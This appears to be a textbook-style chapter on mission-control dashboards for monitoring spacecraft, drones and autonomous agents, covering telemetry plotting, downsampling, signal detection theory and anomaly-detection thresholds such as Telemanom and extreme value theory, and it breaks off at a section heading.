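# Mission-control dashboards for monitoring autonomous agents: telemetry plots, alerts and displayed confidence

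## What operators watch, and the measures used to judge their displays

A mission-control dashboard is one or more screens that people use to monitor a machine they cannot inspect directly, such as a spacecraft, a rover, a drone or a program on a distant server. The machine sends back telemetry, which consists of measurements and event messages about its own state. Each quantity in the telemetry, such as battery voltage over time, is called a channel. A dashboard usually plots some of the channels over time and lists alerts, which signal that a detector has found a possible anomaly. An anomaly is any behaviour that departs from expectation, whether or not it is a fault. Some newer dashboards also display the confidence level of each detection. The operator is the person who watches the dashboard and can intervene. When the machine is an autonomous agent, which chooses its own actions towards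 a goal, the operator mostly watches and intervenes only occasionally.

### The parts of a working dashboard

Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2021), in *MTV*, followed the engineers of a communications satellite company for three years. Each spacecraft's telemetry database holds around 37,000 channels from nine subsystems. The engineers set limits on the channels and investigated whatever crossed them. This produced about 20 alarms a day, most of them false and settled within a few hours. The engineers watched only a few hundred channels to keep the work manageable, and they had to switch between Excel and Matlab to compare several at once. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes many spacecraft monitoring systems as still dependent on fixed limits of this kind.

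The dashboard that Liu and colleagues built with these engineers, also called MTV, has three parts that recur in most such systems. The main area shows plots of the chosen channels, stacked on the same horizontal timeline, with suspicious stretches in a warning colour. The shared timeline lets an engineer see when two channels behaved abnormally in the same hour, which suggests a common cause. Next to the plots, an alert panel lists each flagged event with its start and end times, comments from colleagues, and a tag such as "investigate", "postpone" or "normal". The panel directs attention and records what the team has already decided. Finally, each event that the detector finds has a severity score, which measures how far the signal departed from the detector's prediction, not the probability that something has broken.

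During the trial, an engineer tagged a flagged section of a temperature channel "investigate", suspected a gap in the data and suggested checking two related channels. A colleague found those two normal, switched the plot from six-hour to six-minute steps, and saw a flat line where the software had filled in missing readings by repeating the last valid one. A third engineer agreed and changed the tag to "normal".

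A true confidence indicator serves a different purpose from a severity score, as a display for drone pilots shows. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) presents a screen for pilots who must film wild herds without frightening them. A coloured bar shows what fraction of the animals have their heads up, relative to a threshold that the pilot sets with a slider. The screen also shows the live video, the battery level, the navigation mode and the confidence of the model that classifies the animals' behaviour, which helps the pilot judge whether to trust the bar. When that confidence drops below 0.5 for an animal, the software leaves the animal out of the count. If it drops below 0.5 for every animal, as it may in poor light, the software notifies the pilot that the model is performing badly.

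Other designs use the confidence figure directly in a decision. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) presents a robotic lander's control system, which grades digging sites by their predicted chance of success and counts 60–79% as medium confidence. Operators may allow digging at medium-confidence sites when time or power is running short.

### From control rooms to agents

This arrangement is older than the autonomous agents it is now used to monitor. NASA has run its human spaceflights from the Mission Control Center in Houston since June 1965, and concepts from those first years remain in use. During Apollo, according to Time's *The Moon*, 30 controllers sat there at four rows of consoles and followed some 1,500 changing items on gauges, dials and meters. Refineries, chemical works and power stations had separately developed similar control rooms, with instruments on panel boards at a safe distance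 from the process and rows of labelled alarm windows, called annunciators, that lit up when a value went out of range.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led regulators to examine those alarm windows closely. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed four functions of an annunciator system: alerting the operator, communicating the problem's priority and nature, guiding the response, and confirming that the response had worked. A flashing light by itself performs only the first of these functions.

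General-purpose software then brought the same layout to other machines. NASA uses its open-source framework Open MCT to analyse spacecraft data and operate experimental rovers, and offers it as a basis for monitoring anything that produces telemetry. Its stacked plots give each channel its own vertical scale and keep the time axes synchronized (Hacskaylo and Truong, 2021, *Open MCT User's Guide*). Administrators of the ground systems for SVOM, an astronomy satellite, use a single program, Grafana, to plot both the health of their servers and live mission data, with rules that send a notification when a disk fills up, data go missing or a connection drops (*The SVOM French Science Center Infrastructure*, 2026). A software agent's equivalent of this telemetry is its trace, the time-ordered list of its steps, tool calls and outputs.

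In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) describe the US Defense Department's plan to have each operator supervise several unmanned vehicles instead of controlling one. Operators would monitor goals and missions rather than vehicles and sensors. Cook and Smallman doubted that displays designed for controlling a single vehicle would suit this work.

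### Detection, diagnosis and resolution

*NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) divides the response to an anomaly in human spaceflight into detection (noticing the event), diagnosis (working out its cause and likely effects) and resolution (choosing a remedy and carrying it out).

On the International Space Station, more than 80 specialists on the ground detect problems by watching telemetry that the crew normally cannot see. Diagnosing a problem means repeatedly guessing at a cause and testing the guess, sometimes by having an astronaut try something on board. Resolving it may depend on whether a spare part exists and when the next cargo ship leaves. On a flight to Mars, signals would take up to 20 minutes each way, so the crew would have to do nearly all the monitoring for critical events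 themselves and might have to diagnose some of them without help from the ground.

A display can therefore improve one step without improving the others. A louder alarm may help operators detect a problem sooner without helping them find its cause. In the satellite engineers' exchange, the coloured stretch on the plot flagged the event, but the diagnosis came from the finer time step. A dashboard without that option would have flagged the event just as promptly. An experiment that records only how fast people respond to an alert doesn't measure whether they then find the right fault.

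### Hits, false alarms and rare events

The terms used to judge detectors come from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) sets out the theory's basic form. A detector compares a noisy measurement with a threshold and raises an alert if the measurement is above it. An alert during a real event is a hit, a real event without an alert is a miss, and an alert without a real event is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate F is the share of normal cases that do.

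Lowering the threshold raises H and F together, so neither rate alone measures the quality of a detector. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. If the measurements follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal operation and one for real events, d′ is the distance between their peaks and does not depend on the threshold. A detector with d′ = 0 cannot distinguish real events from normal operation. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave experiment participants a weak aid (H = 0.69, F = 0.31, d′ = 1) and a better one (H = 0.87, F = 0.13, d′ = 2.3).

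An operator facing an alert needs a different number, the chance that this alert is real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate p, the share of all cases in which a real event is present. Real events produce alerts in a fraction Hp of cases, and normal operation produces them in a fraction F(1 − p), so

PPV = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

Take a very good detector, with H = 0.95 and F = 0.01, and let one case in a thousand be a real event. In 100,000 cases the results would be:

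| | Real event | Normal operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 9%. The detector's sensitivity (d′) is close to 4, far higher than that of either aid in Douer and Meyer's experiment. Their weak aid still had a PPV of 60%, because 40% of the items shown were defective. At a base rate of one in a thousand, its PPV would be about 0.2%. Raising the detector's threshold until the false-alarm rate (F) falls to 0.001 would increase its PPV to about 45%, but the hit rate (H) would fall to about 0.81 and misses would rise from 5 to 19.

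A base rate of one in a thousand is high for spaceflight. Buckland and colleagues put the rate of significant anomalies needing urgent diagnosis by Mission Control at 1.7 a year, averaged over the life of the International Space Station, and at three to four a year in its early "burn-in" phase. Suppose a detector with the same H and F judged the station once an hour. The base rate would be about 0.0002, and fewer than 2 alerts in 100 would be real, with some 88 false alarms a year. If it judged once a minute, the PPV would drop to about 0.03%, so a base rate means little until what counts as a case is defined. This calculation is rough because it leaves out lesser anomalies and treats each hour or minute as independent of the last. Anomalies that are rare per hour can still be common per mission. Ten of the eleven crewed Apollo flights had a significant anomaly for which the crew relied heavily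 on the ground.

### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is not acting while there is no alert. Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as quickly dropping the current task to attend to the alert, and a reliant one as continuing with other work, expecting the system to warn of trouble. Compliance and reliance are partly independent, and different factors affect them.

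In the table, the system is right more than 99.99% of the time when it is silent, but only about one alert in eleven is correct. Operators who learn this from experience have good reason to rely on the system's silence and little reason to comply with its alerts. The habit of ignoring unreliable alarms is one of the main problems in designing an alert panel.

### Measures of outcome

Studies of dashboards mostly report some mixture of accuracy, time, workload, situation awareness and trust. Accuracy has to be measured for the operator and the display together. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together at best, and that poor weighting of the alarm can lose more accuracy than the alarm adds. Douer and Meyer observed such a loss among 60 students who sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by length, with a red or green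 light to help. Students whose own d′ was 1 reached only 2.0 with the better aid, when they would have scored 2.3 by following the light alone. Sorting rectangles is very different from flight control, but the experiment is enough to show that the detector's accuracy can't be taken as the accuracy of the operator and detector together.

Measures of time also need careful interpretation. Kline and colleagues replayed seven recorded drone missions through their software. In the four where the animals became disturbed, the alert came on average 51 seconds before the herd fled. They assumed that a pilot would react within five seconds and projected a large drop in disturbance. No pilot used the screen in that test, so the 51 seconds measure only the detector's performance, and the projected drop depends on an assumed human response.

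Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. In the SAGAT method, researchers pause the task and ask people questions that have right answers; in the SART method, people rate their own awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, used both, together with the Bedford workload scale and performance logs. When the fleet grew from 5 drones to 10, the SAGAT score for perceiving the drones' status fell from 0.88 to 0.59, but the number of inspection points covered per drone fell only from 39.6 to 38.2, so the logs alone would have shown little of the loss in awareness. Researchers measure trust either by questionnaire or from behaviour. Douer and Meyer inferred it from how far people shifted their own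 threshold when the light changed colour.

Ratings of the display itself are the easiest data to collect but the weakest evidence of whether it helps operators. In *SafeSpect* (2025), a comparison of displays for drone inspection, mean confidence in using the interface rose from 3.47 out of 7 with a tablet to 4.87 with either of two augmented-reality displays. The percentage that participants marked in the inspection task did not differ significantly between the displays. The published statistics imply about 15 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the rise in confidence is not evidence of one. A diagnosis can be checked against the actual cause, but an operator who gets it wrong and never finds out may rate the display just as highly.

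Six satellite engineers evaluated MTV on real telemetry. They added 45 events to the 146 that the detector had flagged and praised the tool warmly in interviews, but they had helped design it, and nobody measured whether they found causes faster or more often than with their old tools. Cook and Smallman, by contrast, interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles about their expectations of future automation. They did not collect the specialists' display preferences, because their earlier research had found that even experts have poor intuitions about which displays work.

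## Plotting many telemetry channels on one time axis

Before sensor readings appear on a telemetry plot, software timestamps and transmits them, fills in missing values, discards most of the points and joins the rest with a line. Each step can create a pattern that never occurred on the machine. The risk is greatest when operators compare channels to find a cause, because a timing error in one channel can reverse the apparent order of two events.

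### Time stamps, clocks and delays

The most useful time stamp records when the sensor took the reading. However, the computers on a machine often have separate clocks that drift. Suppose a rover's wheel motor stalls and the battery voltage drops half a second later because the stalled motor draws more current. If the battery unit's clock is two seconds slow, the plot will show the voltage dropping 1.5 seconds before the stall, and an operator may conclude that a power fault stopped the motor. Putting every channel on one reference clock prevents this. If some timing error remains, the display should show how large it is.

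In *er.autopilot 1.0*, Raji, Caporale and colleagues (2023) checked how well their autonomous race car had detected an opponent by comparing its log with the other team's. They aligned the two logs using time stamps from the cars' satellite navigation receivers. At 75 m/s, a clock error of a tenth of a second would have shifted a car's apparent position by 7.5 metres, more than its own length.

Each transmitted reading also has a time of receipt. A signal from Mars can arrive 20 minutes after the event, and a rover out of contact may store its readings and send them later. If it records a slow warming over six hours and then transmits everything in ten minutes, a plot by time of receipt shows the warming as a ten-minute surge. Dashboards should therefore plot readings by the time of the event. They should also store the time of receipt, because anyone reviewing an operator's decision needs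 to know which readings had arrived when it was made.

A plot by time of event is incomplete at its right-hand edge because late readings are still coming in. An operator who looks at 12:05 and again at 12:20 may see different readings for noon. If the link fails and the software keeps extending the last value, a dead channel looks like a steady one. Ending the line at the last reading and printing the age of that reading next to the channel's name prevents this confusion. Raji and colleagues' car came to a controlled stop by itself if it lost contact with the base station, so the crew did not have to notice the lost link.

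Limited bandwidth also means that some data is dropped before it reaches the dashboard. The racing team's software cut every signal to five readings a second before transmission, and the crew watched live plots of steering commands, tyre temperatures and distance from the planned path. The car's controller ran at 100 cycles a second, so at most one steering command in 20 could appear on the plot. Zooming in can't recover the other 19, so the display should show the rate at which each channel arrived.

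### Gaps and what fills them

When readings are missing, the software must either leave a gap or fill it with artificial values. Suppose a temperature reads 20 °C at noon and 40 °C at two o'clock, with no readings in between. A straight line between the two points suggests steady warming, even if the temperature reached 90 °C at one o'clock and then fell. Repeating the last valid reading (zero-order hold) produces a flat line and then a sudden jump. Filling the gap with the channel's long-term mean, say 25 °C, produces two jumps.

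MTV, the satellite dashboard described in the previous section, fills gaps with the mean by default, but the satellite engineers asked for zero-order hold. Zero-order hold produced the supposed temperature anomaly that three of the engineers traced to missing data. Liu and colleagues report that, at six-hour steps, the stretch looked unusual even compared with the most similar stretches the software could find in the same channel.

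Suppose a channel swings between 10 and 30 °C on every orbit and averages 20 °C. If the readings stop at 30 °C and the software repeats that value for three hours out of six, the six-hour mean rises to 25 °C. A plot of six-hour means shows an unexplained bump, and only a finer time step reveals the flat line that caused it. In the trial, missing values caused many of the events that MTV's detector flagged.

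The engineers preferred a step chart, which holds each value level until the next reading and then jumps, because it made gaps easier to follow under zero-order hold. An ordinary line chart slopes from one point to the next, which blends the filled stretch into its surroundings. Even on a step chart, a long level stretch could be either a gap or a constant temperature. The software can remove this ambiguity by breaking the line, shading the missing interval, or drawing filled values in a different style. Liu and colleagues left marking missing values in the plot as future work.

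### Downsampling

A plot is seldom more than a few thousand pixels wide, but a sensor that reports 100 times a second produces 4.32 million readings in 12 hours. Jugel, Jerzak and colleagues (2014) calculated in *M4* that an engineer requesting that much data would have to wait for about 260 megabytes to load. Software therefore downsamples the readings, reducing them to a manageable number, and the downsampling method determines whether a brief fault remains visible.

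Averaging is the riskiest common method for this purpose. Take a channel that sits at 20 °C but reads 60 °C for three minutes of one hour. Its hourly mean is

(57 × 20 + 3 × 60) / 60 = 22 °C

If the limit is 50 °C, the channel has exceeded it by 10 degrees, but a plot of hourly means shows a rise of only two degrees, which most operators would ignore.

Keeping one reading per hour is no safer. The reading has a one-in-twenty chance of falling within the three-minute hot period, and if it does, the plotted line rises for an hour and falls for an hour, so the hot period appears to last two hours. Regular sampling can also create false slow cycles. If a heater switches on every 10 minutes and is sampled every 11 minutes, the plot shows a cycle that repeats every 110 minutes.

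Minimum–maximum downsampling keeps the lowest and highest reading in each time slot, here 20 and 60 °C, so the peak stays visible however far the operator zooms out. But it doesn't show how long the peak lasted. On a month-long plot, a channel that spikes for three minutes every hour and one that spends half its time at 60 °C both look like a solid band from 20 to 60 °C. A line for the mean drawn over the band would distinguish the two.

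The minimum and maximum of each pixel column are not enough to reproduce the original plot exactly. Suppose one column contains the readings 30, 20, 60 and 30, and the next contains 30, 40, 20 and 30. In the full data, the line passes from the first column to the second at 30. If the software keeps only the minima and maxima, the line runs from 60 to 40, and it can colour pixels above 40 in the second column, although no reading in that column is above 40.

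The M4 algorithm of Jugel and colleagues corrects this by keeping two more readings per column:

1. Divide the visible time range into equal slots, one for each column of pixels in the plot.
2. In each slot, find the readings with the lowest value, the highest value, the earliest time and the latest time.
3. Keep those readings with their original time stamps, discard the others, and join the kept ones in order of time.

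Jugel and colleagues proved that the result matches a plot of the full data pixel for pixel, provided that each pixel is either on or off. Their proof uses the fact that a continuous line within one column colours every pixel between its lowest and highest points, so those two points are enough to draw the line there. They also observed that only one segment connects neighbouring columns, running from the last reading of one to the first reading of the next.

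With M4, a plot w pixels wide needs at most 4w readings. At 2,000 pixels, that is 8,000 readings instead of 4.32 million. In an example from the University of Washington's *CSE442 Scalability* teaching slides, M4 reduces a million readings, taken one per second, to 2,653 plotted points. When Jugel and colleagues drew 40,000 machine readings on a grid of 100 by 20 pixels, averaging got more than 100 pixels wrong, minimum–maximum got 30 wrong, and M4 got none wrong. Some of the minimum–maximum errors were long false lines next to the tallest spikes.

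Real dashboards seldom meet the conditions of the proof. Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2023), in *Data Point Selection for Line Chart Visualization*, tested four downsampling methods on five kinds of signal in three popular plotting packages. All three packages smooth the edges of lines with intermediate shades by default, and two do not let the user turn this off. With smoothing, M4 leaves small errors in shading. M4 also needs the exact width of the plot in pixels, which changes whenever someone resizes the window.

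When the number of points was limited, minimum–maximum and Largest-Triangle-Three-Buckets (LTTB) gave the closest matches. LTTB takes from each slot the reading that forms the largest triangle with the point it has just kept and the average of the next slot. It tends to alternate between high and low values, so it can omit the series' highest reading, a serious fault on a display meant to reveal extremes. Van Der Donckt and colleagues also derived a rule for how many points are enough. On a plot 800 pixels wide with a line two pixels thick, the image stops improving much beyond about 800 points for LTTB, 1,200 for minimum–maximum and 2,400 for M4.

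These comparisons measured differences between images, with no human viewers, and the signals had no gaps. M4 reproduces the plot of the full data, including any straight line drawn across missing readings. The software therefore has to split the channel at each gap before it downsamples, or the plot will hide the gap.

### Stacked plots, overlaid lines and horizon graphs

Designers can fit many channels on one screen by stacking small plots, so that each channel has its own strip, or by overlaying the lines on one set of axes and using colour to tell them apart. A horizon graph saves height by cutting the vertical range into bands, laying the bands on top of each other in progressively darker shades, and flipping negative values upwards in another colour. With two bands, it needs a quarter of the height of an ordinary line chart that covers the same positive and negative range.

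Heer, Kong and Agrawala (2009), in *Sizing the Horizon*, measured how the folding in horizon graphs affects readers' speed and accuracy. In each trial, participants saw two charts with one marked point on each, chose the larger value and estimated the difference on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first experiment, 18 engineering students read horizon graphs that were 40 pixels high and had two, three or four bands. The average error was about 4 units with two or three bands and 5.6 with four. Estimates took 2.9 seconds longer with three bands than with two, and another 1.9 seconds with four.

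A second experiment tested 30 undergraduates on ordinary line charts, one-band folded charts and two-band folded charts at heights of 48, 24, 12 and 6 pixels. Errors on the line charts and one-band charts grew below 24 pixels. Two-band charts kept roughly the same accuracy at every height and were at least as accurate as the others at 12 pixels and below, but each estimate took about two seconds longer. They do better at small heights because folding enlarges the scale, so a two-band chart 12 pixels high has as many pixels per unit of value as a line chart 48 pixels high.

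Participants in this experiment picked the larger of the two values correctly at least 98% of the time, so the layouts differed mainly in how well people judged amounts. Reducing the height of any of the charts from 48 to 24 pixels made estimates about a second faster, with little loss of accuracy. On the screens used, 24 pixels measured 6.8 millimetres, and a modern display with smaller pixels would need more of them to reach the same height. Heer and colleagues did not test whether the result depends on the number of pixels or on physical height.

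Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist (2010), in *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series*, compared more channels and more layouts. Sixteen students, all with experience of reading graphs, used overlaid lines, stacked small plots, two-band horizon graphs and "braided" graphs, which are overlaid lines with the area beneath them filled in. The charts contained two, four or eight series in a total height of 48, 96 or 192 pixels. Each participant completed 216 trials, divided among three tasks:

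| Task | Fastest layouts |
|---|---|
| Find the series with the highest value at one moment | Overlaid lines and braided graphs |
| Compare the series at a different moment for each | Stacked plots and horizon graphs |
| Find the series that rose most over the whole period | Overlaid lines and stacked plots |

The layout affected speed but not accuracy. More series made people slower and less accurate, and smaller charts made them less accurate. In an informal follow-up with four experienced users and up to 16 series, adding series slowed people less with the separate layouts than with the shared ones. Javed and colleagues attribute the pattern to a trade-off between moving the eyes up and down across separate plots and following one line among several overlaid ones.

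In their test, Javed and colleagues gave all the series in a chart the same vertical scale, but a spacecraft's channels are in volts, degrees and revolutions per minute. If voltage and temperature share a set of axes, the point where their lines cross is arbitrary because it depends on the chosen scales. Overlaying is therefore best kept for channels in the same unit, such as several thermometers on one tank, where a line that leaves the group stands out. Stacked plots are safer for mixed units, and they show when channels changed rather than which value was higher.

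Horizon graphs suit a dense overview, but the ones in these experiments showed negative values in red. On a dashboard that also uses red for problems, the colour would have two meanings.

Participants in both studies read static charts of artificial data and answered within seconds. None had to notice or explain an unexpected fault. In *Interactive Horizon Graphs*, Perin, Vernier and Fekete proposed combining small line charts and horizon graphs in a display that the viewer can pan and zoom. This is closer to how an engineer works, but most of the numbers above come from people reading static charts.

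### Shared cursors, linked zooming and the order of channels

A shared cursor is a vertical line that marks the same moment on all the stacked plots, usually with each channel's value printed beside it. It spares the operator from judging by eye whether a dip in the third plot lines up with a spike in the ninth. If one channel reports every second and another every ten minutes, the slower channel's printed value may be almost ten minutes old, or the software may have interpolated it. Printing each value with the time of the reading it came from makes this clear.

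Linked zooming applies a change of time range in one plot to all the others. Without it, an operator can easily compare an hour of one channel with a day of another by mistake. If zooming also rescales the vertical axis automatically, a variation of 0.02 volts can fill the height of a battery's plot and make the battery look unstable. Fixed scales, or faint marks showing each channel's normal range, let operators see that such variations are small.

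Zooming and live updating also change which readings the downsampling method selects, so peaks may appear to shift or change height even though the data have not changed. Van Der Donckt and colleagues measured this effect by slightly moving and resizing the visible range and comparing the lines before and after. Minimum–maximum was the most stable method on four of the five signals and tied for first with LTTB on the fifth. It treats each slot independently, while in LTTB the reading selected in one slot affects the selection in the next. On pure noise, LTTB was the least stable of the four methods. For a live dashboard, minimum–maximum's stability may matter more than M4's exactness under ideal conditions.

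MTV uses a form of linked zooming, in which an engineer drags across part of a channel in the stacked overview and a larger plot below shows that stretch in detail. Side panels show the channel's daily, monthly and yearly cycles as small circular charts and search its history for stretches of similar shape. The detailed plot shows only one channel at a time, so engineers cannot see anomalies from two channels side by side at that scale. Liu and colleagues designed MTV for reviewing past data, with updates every day or week, so their trials did not test live monitoring.

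The order of the stacked plots matters because people notice a coincidence more easily between neighbours. MTV places channels close together when their anomalies overlap in time. For two channels a and b, it calculates

similarity = (length of time when both are anomalous) / (the smaller of the two channels' total anomalous time)

In Liu and colleagues' example, channel a is anomalous from time 1 to 5 and from 8 to 12, a total of 8 units. Channel b is anomalous from 4 to 6 and from 9 to 11, a total of 4. They overlap from 4 to 5 and from 9 to 11, a total of 3. The similarity is the overlap divided by the smaller total, so that a channel with few anomalies can still score highly against one with many. Here it is 3/4, or 0.75, whereas dividing by all the time when either channel was anomalous would give only 3/9. t-SNE, a standard technique, then converts the pairwise scores into a single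 position for each channel, and MTV sorts the plots from top to bottom by that position.

The measure gives a perfect score of 1 when a channel's one brief anomaly falls within a month-long anomaly in another channel, even if the two are unrelated. A channel with no anomalies gets no score, because the divisor is zero, although a channel that stayed normal can rule out a suspected cause. If a lost radio link interrupts 20 channels and the detector flags the values filled in for the gap, all 20 will overlap almost perfectly and appear together as if they shared a fault on board. Engineers therefore need to be able to override the automatic order, for instance to keep channels of one subsystem together.

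The practical argument for synchronized plots is strong, since any comparison of timing requires a common scale. Heer et al. and Javed et al. used static charts, and Liu et al. tested a single synchronized display. None of them compared synchronized plots with unsynchronized ones, so their results do not show how many more faults operators find, or how much sooner, when the axes move together.

### The two trials of MTV

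The trial with six satellite experts used 55 real channels of power, temperature and attitude data covering five years. The experts assembled four cases of 4 to 12 channels each. Three included environmental channels such as the Sun's elevation, which can show that an odd temperature has an ordinary explanation. The experts then had 24 hours to examine all four cases whenever they liked, while recording their screens and thinking aloud. They wrote 411 comments across the 191 events flagged by the detector or added by hand. At the end, 21% of the events were still tagged "investigate" because the experts found them hard to explain.

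The second trial had 25 participants from outside the satellite industry, only eight of whom had stock-market experience. After a short training session and some guided exercises, they annotated unusual movements in three share prices and a market index, and they could search the news for reasons. They annotated 25 of the 27 events the detector had flagged and added 11 of their own. Two volunteers with stock-market experience judged 61 of the 65 tags and 117 of the 128 comments sensible. Participants rated the stacked overview 4.60 out of 5 for helpfulness, the detailed plot 4.76, and the circular charts of periodic patterns 4.04, though they disagreed much more about the circular charts.

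These results show that both groups could use the display and produce explanations that others found reasonable, but not that the explanations were right. The volunteers judged whether a comment made sense, not whether it identified the cause, and some news story can be found for almost any movement in a share price.

Neither trial can show that the layout helped, because no group did the same work with another display. The satellite experts might have found their 45 additional events because of the aligned plots, because they spent a day concentrating on 28 channels at most, or because they could read each other's comments. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give comparable engineers the same telemetry with known faults, vary only the display, and count the faults each group found and correctly explained.

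## How a detector turns telemetry into an anomaly alert

The simplest detector is a pair of fixed limits, like those the satellite engineers set on their channels. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) note in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* that such limits are fast to check, need almost no computing power and work in surprisingly many situations. The operator can also see at once why an alert appeared, for example because a battery reads 55 °C and its limit is 50 °C.

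### What fixed limits miss

Suppose a tank's temperature normally cycles between 10 and 30 °C, with limits at 5 and 35 °C. If the sensor sticks at 20 °C, every reading stays within the limits even though the cycle has stopped. Engineers call this a contextual anomaly, because the value is ordinary but wrong for that moment. For *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues searched incident reports from the Curiosity Mars rover and from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. They labelled 105 anomalous stretches in 82 channels. Forty-three of the stretches were contextual, and limits could have caught only a few of those.

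Fixed limits can also produce alerts when nothing is wrong. As Liu and colleagues point out, a satellite may send unusual readings during an eclipse. Manoeuvres and mode changes may have the same effect. Engineers can widen the limits to prevent these alerts, but then more faults go unnoticed.

### From a forecast to an event

A prediction-based detector learns how a channel normally behaves and looks for departures from that behaviour. The one that Hundman and colleagues built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, known as Telemanom, trains a small neural network for each channel. It works in six steps:

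1. Forecast the next reading from the previous 250 readings and from data on recent commands to the spacecraft.
2. Take the error, which is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual reading.
3. Smooth the errors with a running average that gives recent ones more weight. Forecasts often mistime an abrupt but normal change, and smoothing shrinks the resulting spike.
4. Set a threshold θ = μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent smoothed errors.
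5. Join consecutive smoothed errors above θ into one event.
6. Give the event a severity score, s = (peak error − θ) / (μ + σ).

Take a channel with one reading a minute, μ = 0.10, σ = 0.05 and k = 3. The threshold is 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25. Let each smoothed error be 20% of the new error plus 80% of the previous smoothed error. At 14:00 a fault raises the error from 0.10 to 0.60. The smoothed error rises only to 0.20, so a glitch lasting one minute would cause no alert. At 14:01 it reaches 0.28 and the event begins. By 14:09 it has climbed to 0.55. The fault then ends, but the smoothed error stays above the threshold until 14:13. The score is

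s = (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.10 + 0.05) = 2

The dashboard would therefore show an event from 14:01 to 14:13, although the fault lasted from 14:00 to 14:09. An operator who compares this event with a command sent at 14:00 needs to know that the event's start and end times are approximate.

Telemanom does not use a fixed k. It tries values from 2.5 to 10 and keeps the one that gives the largest value of

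(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + m²)

Here n is the number of smoothed errors above the threshold, and m is the number of separate events they form. Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which the mean and standard deviation would fall if those errors were removed. The numerator favours a threshold that isolates a few very large errors, and the denominator penalises one that flags many readings or many events.

In the tests, each threshold used the previous 2,100 one-minute values, or 35 hours. A normal weekly event can look new in so short a history, so Hundman and colleagues added a pruning step that sorts events by peak error and checks for a clear drop from one peak to the next. In their example, two events peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest error below the threshold is 0.00994, so the drops are 23% and 7%. With a minimum drop of 10%, the larger event remains an anomaly and the smaller one counts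 as normal.

Pruning raised precision (positive predictive value, or PPV) from 48.9% to 87.5% and lowered recall (the hit rate) from 84.8% to 80.0%, which works out to about 81 fewer false detections and five more missed anomalies. Recall was 85.5% for SMAP but only 69.4% for Curiosity, whose activities vary more from day to day. The training data usually covered two days and did not include some of the rover's activities. The same difficulty should affect any machine that often does something new.

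Hundman and colleagues warn that their precision figures are too optimistic for daily use, because the test covered only channels with a known anomaly, over about five days each. When SMAP's engineers tried the system on more than 700 channels, it found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms were a major obstacle to its adoption. One remedy was to require a minimum score for alerts on each troublesome channel. If engineers have marked several alerts on a channel as false, the software can set the minimum near the highest score among those alerts. Real faults with lower scores will then also go unreported.

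### Why the severity score is not a probability

A score of 2 means the peak error exceeded the threshold by twice the sum of μ and σ, not that the alert is twice as likely to be real as one with a score of 1. The score has no upper bound, and it depends on how predictable the channel has been recently. If μ were 0.20 and σ were 0.10, the threshold would be 0.50, and the same peak of 0.55 would score only 0.17.

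The formula also doesn't account for how often anomalies occur or which earlier alerts were real. A planned manoeuvre absent from the network's training data could score 10, while a slow leak could score 0.5. Turning scores into probabilities requires a history of alerts with known outcomes.

The threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. On a normal curve, about 0.1% of values lie above μ + 3σ, but Hundman and colleagues tested every set of smoothed errors and found that none followed a normal curve. At the same precision of 87.5%, a detector that assumed a normal curve found 66.7% of the anomalies, compared with 80.0% for the one that didn't.

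### Thresholds from extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. It lets engineers set a threshold by modelling only the highest scores, without assuming anything about the shape of the rest. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, apply it in three steps:

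1. Find a preliminary threshold u that only the top 2% of the scores used for calibration exceed.
2. Subtract u from each of those scores and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the results. Its scale b describes how far scores typically exceed u, and its shape ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out.
3. Choose a target α, the share of scores that should exceed the final threshold T, and calculate

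T = u + (b/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where p is the share of scores above u, here 0.02. When ξ is close to zero, the formula becomes T = u + b × ln(p/α).

Suppose u = 0.40 and b = 0.05. With a target of 1%, which Alcarria and colleagues used, T is about 0.43 if ξ is zero and 0.44 if ξ is 0.3. With a target of 1 in 10,000, T is 0.66 if ξ is zero and 1.05 if ξ is 0.3. The shape of the tail therefore matters most for very rare alarms, where there are the fewest past scores to estimate it from.

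Alcarria and colleagues' software retrains the detector every month and moves the threshold only 5% of the way towards the new estimate. This prevents one odd month from changing the threshold much, but after a lasting change in the scores, the threshold would have moved less than half the distance in a year. They stress that α is a target false alarm rate, not a guaranteed one, because the next month's scores may be distributed differently from those used for calibration.

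### A thousand channels at once

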